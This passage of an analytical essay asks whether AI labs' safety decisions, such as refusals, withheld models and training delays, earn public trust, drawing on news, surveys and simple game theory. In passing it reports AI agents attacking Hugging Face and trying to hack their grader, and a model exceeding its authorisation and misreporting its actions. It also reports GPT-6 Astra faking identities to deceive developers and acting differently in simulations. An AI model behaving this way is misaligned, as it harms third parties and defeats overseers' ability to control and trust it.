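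ChatGPT's losses look much more like the continuation of an earlier decline, and most of them had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Its share of daily US users had fallen from 57% in August to 42% in February, or about 2.5 points a month. In March it fell by a little over 3 points, while downloads grew by 8%.

Politics is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. QuitGPT began in early February, weeks before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers also objected to the immigration authorities' use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. By the time OpenAI signed the deal, the boycott already had a website, celebrity supporters and instructions for leaving.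 Trump's description of Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" gave his opponents another reason to choose Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* found people citing Brockman's donation among their reasons for leaving. App data doesn't record how people vote, so someone who deleted ChatGPT that weekend may have been judging OpenAI's conduct, Trump, or both.

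In March, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but that total is of limited use because, as Everything-PR notes, it included people who had only promised to stop or had shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had cancelled a paid subscription, they would have made up about 5% of OpenAI's 50 million subscribers.

Google is a rough control, because it took no part in the dispute and QuitGPT recommended Gemini as an alternative. Gemini's American downloads grew by 9%, compared with an average daily rise of 2%, but Claude's grew several times faster, so people were choosing Anthropic in particular, not just leaving OpenAI. Some may have admired its stand, and others may have first heard of Claude when the president attacked Anthropic.

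### Two kinds of pressure

Digiday concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". The first half of that claim is well supported. Neither chatbot changed much that weekend, so the companies' actions and the publicity about them must explain much of the sudden movement of users. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude the following week, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

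The second half is less certain. CNN covered the weaker pledge, Kaplan discussed it with Time, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported it alongside Hegseth's threats. It didn't stop Claude from growing. But nobody measured how many of the new users had heard about it, and the refusal came only two days later, leaving little time for a separate reaction to appear. Pulsar's "before" score covers days on both sides of the policy change, so it can't show whether the change hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's 15th place in the Axios Harris ranking has the same problem, because Harris was collecting ratings throughout that week.

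The two events differed in much more than visibility. The refusal involved a powerful opponent, an obvious downside for Anthropic and a subject that people already cared about. The policy change concerned a pause that had never happened, and left Anthropic's existing protections unchanged. A well-informed customer who had read the whole new policy could still have preferred Claude.

The refusal deserves some weight as evidence about Anthropic's character. The contract was small for a company investors valued at $380 billion, but Amodei could not have known how far the government would go, and he refused before the downloads came. Some critics were unimpressed. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess" because Anthropic had exaggerated its models' abilities for years.

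But the refusal showed that Anthropic would hold to a limit when a government threatened it, not that it would hold back a dangerous model when a rival was about to release a similar one. Two days earlier, Anthropic had written that it could not commit to acting alone in that situation. Anyone who took the stand against the Pentagon as proof that Anthropic would stop for safety's sake when its competitors did not was drawing a conclusion that contradicted the company's own policy.

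Nobody asked the people who switched whether they had drawn it. The episode is also poor evidence about launches, because neither company was releasing a consumer product, so people had no new model to try or safeguards to compare. They were reacting to a contract dispute, which made the companies' choices far easier to see than a launch usually does.

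## When companies hold a product back

Since 2019, AI companies have held back several models and given safety as the reason. Many observers were unimpressed, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling people how powerful it is. This can keep delays from making a lab's safety promises more believable, even if rushed launches make them less believable.

### The marketing objection

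The force of this objection depends on how often a careless company would make the same delay. Take again an observer who gives even odds that a lab is a keeper of expensive promises or a breaker. In a given situation 30% of keepers would delay a product, but only 5% of breakers would, because a delay loses sales. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 30 keepers and 5 breakers delay, so by Bayes' rule

P(keeper | delay) = 30 / (30 + 5) ≈ 86%.

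Now suppose that delays also bring flattering headlines and eager investors. Some breakers will delay for the publicity, and if 20% of them do, the result is

P(keeper | delay) = 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%.

The delay now raises the observer's belief by 10 points instead of 36, although the keepers have behaved exactly as before.

The objection can hold even if the company is sincere, because a company can fear its model and still win customers by saying so. The objection's strength depends on whether a company that didn't care about safety would also have found the delay worthwhile, and that depends partly on the danger announced. A company that warns that its model can find flaws in almost any software is also advertising the model's capability. Few customers, however, want a model that is dangerous because it is unreliable, such as one that oversteps its limits and then misreports what it did.

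### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a much smaller version straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

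The delay did OpenAI little harm. It was a non-profit laboratory with no product to sell, so it mainly lost goodwill among researchers who couldn't check its results, some of whom accused it of seeking publicity. The publicity came at a useful time, because OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that March and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nobody has shown that the warning brought in the investment, but a company with no interest in safety could have made the same announcement and benefited from it.

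Critics have treated the warnings about GPT-2 as a false alarm. That is a little unfair, because a staged release should end in full release when the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

Anthropic's case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was easier to check, because software makers can confirm whether the security flaws the model finds are real. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. It gave up some revenue by doing so, though outsiders don't know how much, and it kept selling its other models.

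The marketing objection still fully applies to Mythos, since the warning was about what the model could do. A careless company might also have held such a model back from general sale for fear of lawsuits. Even if every flaw was real, that is evidence about the danger but only weak evidence about Anthropic's character.

Restrictions of this kind were already spreading. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article from that month, which named GPT-Rosalind and Mythos as models whose makers had limited access because of risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological research. Once most companies restrict access, the practice can still make people safer, but it may no longer show that a company is unusually committed to safety.

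### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic in the quarrel over Claude 3, had nothing obvious to gain from this admission.

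A few days later, on September 12, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, Amodei was alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

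He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that current models fail in ways worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, but the rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments.

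The other chief executives responded almost at once. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quotes Sam Altman's reply, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk's, "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and Washington called the whole thing a hoax.

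The executives risked very little with these replies. They had endorsed a slowdown that would also hold back their competitors, and posting agreement on X did not oblige anyone to slow down alone. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also committed to admitting evaluators. This commitment meant more because outsiders could see whether OpenAI kept it.

Television may have given the public its clearest impression of this. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) describes a "Saturday Night Live" sketch from that month in which a comedian playing Amodei said of the leading AI executives, "We do not condone what we are doing." The sketch ended with "I urge you to urge me to stop", a line that later appeared on a protester's sign outside Anthropic's headquarters. The joke depends on Amodei meaning what he says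 and carrying on anyway.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave Amodei's critics a particular reason for suspicion. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed manifestos by technology executives, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he thought it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had made a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

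Karpf also argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. For example, he said that if embedded evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people deeply invested in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Banks accept on-site supervisors because the government requires them to, but an AI company can remove its evaluators.

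Some commentators made the cruder accusation that the companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products, to distract people from everyday harms, or to get smaller competitors banned. In October the widely read blogger Scott Alexander called all these stories clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that independent experts are just as worried, that the executives held these views before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

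The views of independent experts are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Some people have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions. These people's warnings show that it is reasonable to fear AI, but not whether Anthropic will act on that fear. Several of them left their employers because they thought the companies wouldn't act on it.

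Alexander's history is better evidence about Amodei himself. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs, linked to an international body, to prevent an arms race. Amodei published recognisably the same plan nine years later. Because the plan predates Anthropic, he can't have made it up to sell the company's shares.

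The argument that a plot would be dumb is the weakest of the three, because a frightening warning can benefit a company even if nobody plotted. Anthropic's filing for the share sale had 93 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings evidently didn't deter investors, as the company raised $81 billion, the most of any share sale on record.

Karpf and Alexander disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander shows that Amodei believes what he says, which Karpf had already conceded. In the worked example, evidence of sincerity belongs in the observer's starting estimate. An observer who started at 70% instead of 50% would end at 78% after a delay that was also good publicity, but the delay itself would be no stronger evidence than before.

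Karpf's best point is that a sincere person may still put the business first. His remark about the share sale is less convincing, since someone who believes that safety depends on having a careful company at the frontier would want the money too. That defence is too convenient, though, because it would excuse almost anything that made Anthropic richer. Karpf's claim that all of the proposals favour Anthropic soon stopped being true. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Amodei argued that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Companies that want to capture their regulators usually ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits.

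### GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed on September 28, 16 days after the executives' statements, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model was due to power both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

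Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, predicted that people would call OpenAI's decision a stunt to excite investors. Jackson replied that many people who work on AI really do fear it, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. A better reply is that announcing this kind of fault makes a product less appealing. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Carmakers don't announce faulty brakes to sell cars. Gangwar (2026) reported the decision under an unflattering headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

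However, a fault that repels customers gives even a careless company a reason to wait. An agent that ignores its limits could delete a client's files, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. The marketing objection is therefore weak here, but self-interest still explains much of the decision. A delay would be better evidence that a company keeps its promises if the model endangered people other than its customers, customers couldn't notice the danger, and the model was otherwise ready to sell.

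The shelving hurt OpenAI somewhat. It came the day before DevDay, the company's annual event for developers, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month, so it still had new models to sell. It also kept the base model of GPT-6.1 for use in later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it seems to have lost several weeks on one product.

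On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 for exceeding its authority while selling a model with a related fault. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-6.1 was worse, but the public did not have the test scores or the score required to pass.

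The experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision, but it didn't make them trust OpenAI more. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news that companies are willing to stop a release", then asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. That concern applies to OpenAI's plan to reuse the base model.

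Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the news but wanted enforceable rules from governments, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Baronchelli found it strange that anyone was debating the decision, and noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Baronchelli's position counts against the idea that delays earn trust. If holding back a faulty model is the least a company should do, people won't give it much credit for doing so, though they will still blame it for a reckless launch.

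Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but still thought relying on it would be idiotic, partly because of its record of disclosure. The company apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had got into Australian government medical data. Jackson also pointed out that a delay by one company gives the others an opening, whatever its intentions.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good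 enough.

The same essay described other measures. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

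Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026). The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use the improvements when the run begins.

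The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it, because it applies to every new model. Lifland's group predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The group estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants governments to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

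A delay can be expensive for a company and do little for safety, so Amodei and the forecasters may both be right. As evidence of character, the expense matters more. But Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at that price, which implies about 18 billion shares. The day's gain was therefore roughly

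$14.57 × 18 billion ≈ $260 billion.

Marketing probably explains at most part of the rise in Anthropic's share price, although the rise seems to fit the marketing objection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours had spread over the weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption. The shares had also fallen below their offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors had apparently known about the delay for some time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a passage in the prospectus, the document that sets out a share sale for buyers, about what seems to be the same delay. The passage warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic against its competitors and affect revenue growth. The share price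 can't show that the delay was profitable, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

The prospectus also makes the delay more believable. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, whereas an essay on a chief executive's website carries less legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before it had investors' money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it became cautious only after the sale.

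LessWrong readers were split over the announcement, judging by the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One of the two most popular comments said that transferring researchers was another real sacrifice. The other asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage of work anyway. Someone replied that faking a pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it.

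Anthropic could answer the question about its schedule by letting its embedded evaluators report when the run would otherwise have started. Karpf doubted that such evaluators could be independent, but METR, the non-profit that supplies them, has published at least one finding that complicates Anthropic's message. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That finding supports Coxon's warning, though it may well have pleased investors too.

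The November delay came after months of pressure. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, with Coxon among the speakers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into decisions for reasons outsiders can't see. Any of the three could describe the delay.

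In November Anthropic slowed down alone, with no rule requiring it to, although it had written in February that it could not commit to following the strictest protections alone. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei also promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". That promise is broader than anything in the February policy, and he made it in front of the shareholders who would pay for it. Anthropic was in a strong position at the time, and a six-week delay may not have threatened its lead. If the safety work is unfinished in January and a rival has just released a better model, extending the delay would cost Anthropic far more, and people would learn far more about its commitment to safety.

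## Which kinds of governance cooperation need public trust

Governance cooperation is joint work on AI rules among companies, governments, outside evaluators and the public. It can take the form of a voluntary pledge, a law, a pact between rivals or a treaty, and each requires different people to believe different things. Those people often do not include the customers who watched a product launch. These differences are missing from the argument about launches, whose conclusion is that later attempts to agree on rules for AI will suffer once people stop believing AI companies.

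### Who has to believe whom

AI governance involves at least four kinds of cooperation:

- Companies regulate themselves and the public accepts it. People have to believe that the companies will do what they say, or at least not doubt it so much that they demand a law instead.
- Legislators write a law with the industry's advice. They have to believe that the advice is honest, because the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. The public has to believe the legislators and the regulator, but can go on distrusting the companies.
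- Companies agree among themselves to slow down. Each has to believe that the others will really do it.
- States make an agreement. Each government has to believe the other governments.

Only self-regulation depends directly on public trust in AI companies. A law can take the place of that trust. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that California's SB 53 ensures companies' commitments to openness "can't be abandoned quietly later", a benefit that even someone who believes none of Anthropic's promises can recognize.

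The public can affect the other kinds of cooperation indirectly, because voters choose legislators and companies compete for customers' money.

### Two companies deciding whether to slow down

Suppose that two frontier labs each have to choose between slowing down and racing. These are one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
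| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If two competing AI companies both slow down, both get safer technology and neither loses market position. If only one races, it wins customers but leaves much of the danger in place. If both race, they split the market and both face the danger. Slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a company, because it loses its position and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway.

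Let *p* be the probability, in one company's view, that the rival will slow down. The expected payoffs are

slowing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least 2/3. If each company is 60% sure that the other will slow, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, even though both would be better off if they both slowed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which the players want the same outcome and only doubt about each other prevents it.

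Suppose that inspectors can quickly tell each company whether the other is racing. A company that slowed alone could then speed up again before it lost everything, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Slowing is now worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, and the condition 3*p* + 1 ≥ *p* + 2 gives a threshold of 1/2. Two companies that are each 60% sure the other will slow down will now slow down themselves, although neither trusts the other more than before.

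The rival's belief is the one that matters here. Consumers can be wrong about both companies without changing *p*, but they could still change the payoffs. If customers left a company that raced while its rival slowed, cutting that company's payoff from 3 to 2, the threshold would also fall to 1/2. They would have to notice which company was racing and care enough to leave. Even at the height of the boycott in early 2026, ChatGPT lost few of its daily users.

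The problem gets harder with more companies. If one company can spoil the agreement by continuing to race, a company with four rivals needs all four to slow down. If it is 90% sure that each will, independently, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, just short of the threshold. The number of rivals can also grow. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Meta said in October 2026 that its Muse Wonder model had reached the frontier.

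All of this assumes that the companies prefer a joint slowdown. If racing against a slower rival had a payoff of 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, and only a penalty for racing would help, not more trust. The chief executives' endorsements of a slower pace in September were consistent with the assurance game, but a company that planned to race while the others slowed would have posted the same thing.

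### Promises between states

Governments face a similar credibility problem, with higher stakes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An adversary that expected the United States to gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The paper assumes that the United States may build these systems anyway, so it is not about a treaty to slow AI down, but any such treaty would face the same credibility problem.

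They use the four kinds of costly signal that *Decoding Intentions* applied to AI labs, and find two reasons why such signals may fail. The first is that power shifts, so a promise made today has to hold when America is far stronger, and a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial then. In the two-company example, this is like the payoff for racing alone rising from 3 to 10 after both companies had agreed to slow down. The second is that intentions can change, because new leaders take over and those who stay may want different things once they have the power to get them.

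Both problems apply to companies too. A lab's restraint while its rivals are level with it does not show what it would do with a two-year lead. Anthropic's written promise to pause lasted from September 2023 to February 2026, under the same chief executive throughout.

Patell and Guest's alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it difficult or impossible for America to carry out the threat. An adversary then wouldn't need to believe in American goodwill. Such guarantees mostly depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very hard if America were certain to get these capabilities alone. It becomes more feasible if adversaries are unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible, whether America is about to get one, or whether it would abuse it. A modest increase in adversaries' confidence might then be enough to prevent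 a war.

Public opinion plays a small part in cooperation between rival governments, and voters' trust in OpenAI hardly matters to it. A public promise constrains a leader only if some audience would punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if America gained from the breach.

A product could still influence a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. But the analysts were reacting to the program's ability, so a very capable model might alarm Beijing just as much even if its maker released it with great care.

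### Whether distrust blocks rules or drives them

Distrust of AI companies may help ordinary legislation, because people who don't trust a company have a reason to want someone to control it. This is at least as plausible as the view, implied by the argument about launches, that distrust hinders legislation.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. It measured support for slowing AI development and support for bans, each as the average of three answers on a seven-point scale. The questions on slowing development covered public campaigns and government regulation. Those on bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

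The measure of trust in companies addresses safety promises more directly than most polls do. It combines a general question with questions about whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. The measure of trust in government combines one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The measure of trust in AI covers chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing programs. Perceived risk is the average of four answers on human extinction and on harm to the respondent, the country and future generations.

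Bullock and colleagues then estimated how well each measure predicts support for the policies, holding constant the other measures and traits such as age, politics and income. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure were, on average, 0.20 standard deviations more supportive.

| Predictor | Slowing, risk left out | Slowing, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
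|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies less wanted more regulation, but perceived risk mattered much more. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, the coefficient for trust in companies roughly halved for slowing AI and was no longer statistically significant for bans. They suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it affects how dangerous people think AI is. If so, an incident that frightens people should increase support for regulation more than a launch that only annoys them.

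The coefficient for trust in government has the opposite sign, so the argument about launches is most plausible here. Suppose a scandal lowered someone's trust in both companies and government by one standard deviation. If the coefficients were causal, the loss of trust in companies would raise support for slowing AI by 0.27 and the loss of trust in government would lower it by 0.23, leaving it almost unchanged. But the measure of government trust partly measures whether people think regulation can work. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct question about trust, the coefficients were −0.21 for companies and 0.09 for government. On the same assumption, the scandal would then slightly increase the person's support for regulation.

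The coefficients may not reflect cause and effect. A single survey can't show whether distrust makes people want rules or whether people who want rules describe companies as untrustworthy, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test this. The data also date from the year after ChatGPT appeared, before most of the launches discussed here.

Recent polls show public support for outside checks on AI companies. Quinnipiac's respondents, who mostly distrusted AI leaders, overwhelmingly supported compulsory independent safety standards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 adults surveyed on June 18 and 19, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

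Verasight also asked about the motives behind the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry. Of the respondents, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, only 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% said both equally, and 33% didn't know. Suspicion can't explain all of the support for independent review, because at least 46% of respondents supported it without calling the proposals mainly self-serving. People seem to want AI tested for much the same reason they want aircraft tested, whatever they think of the manufacturer.

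People are less sure who should judge the results. If companies and the government disagree about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the companies. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to decide whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Most respondents therefore had no view on whom to trust, which product launches are supposed to help them decide.

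Many Americans also see a role for the companies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 54% thought the government should make rules for companies developing AI and 53% thought the companies should work out shared rules. Respondents could evidently choose both. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules, which is roughly what the safety frameworks are. 72% wanted independent experts to do the testing, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company.

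Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found no agreement in August 2026 on who should oversee AI. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, followed by a coalition of AI companies with 18%. (Just Capital's summary attributes these figures to daily AI users, but they must be for all adults, since it also reports that 29% of daily users chose the coalition, compared with 18% overall.) In the same poll, 72% wanted to pause or slow AI development, and 55% said that doing so would raise their trust in AI models. The 1,000 respondents came from a non-random online panel, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

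Distrust, then, goes with demand for rules, but it doesn't determine which rules legislators should write. Events in Congress are consistent with this. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's warnings on leaving Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers, who were working on a bill from the senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributed Congress's wider interest in AI to recent cyber incidents and a fear that developers might lose control of their models. Both articles concern company conduct rather than consumer launches. Consumer harms have mattered more in the courts, where eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's responses to users.

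The clearest obstacle to the Senate bill was disagreement with Anthropic. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. The report rests on anonymous sources and doesn't show which side wanted the stricter rules. Still, a disagreement with a company whose advice legislators need may delay them in a way that a poll does not.

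### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules that would let governments block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The company also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

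On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

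Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's version would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This is a serious weakness because the companies would choose and pay their evaluators.

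The rules for the court caused as much anger. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. He thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules as models improved. But Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, loss of containment and AI systems that do AI research.

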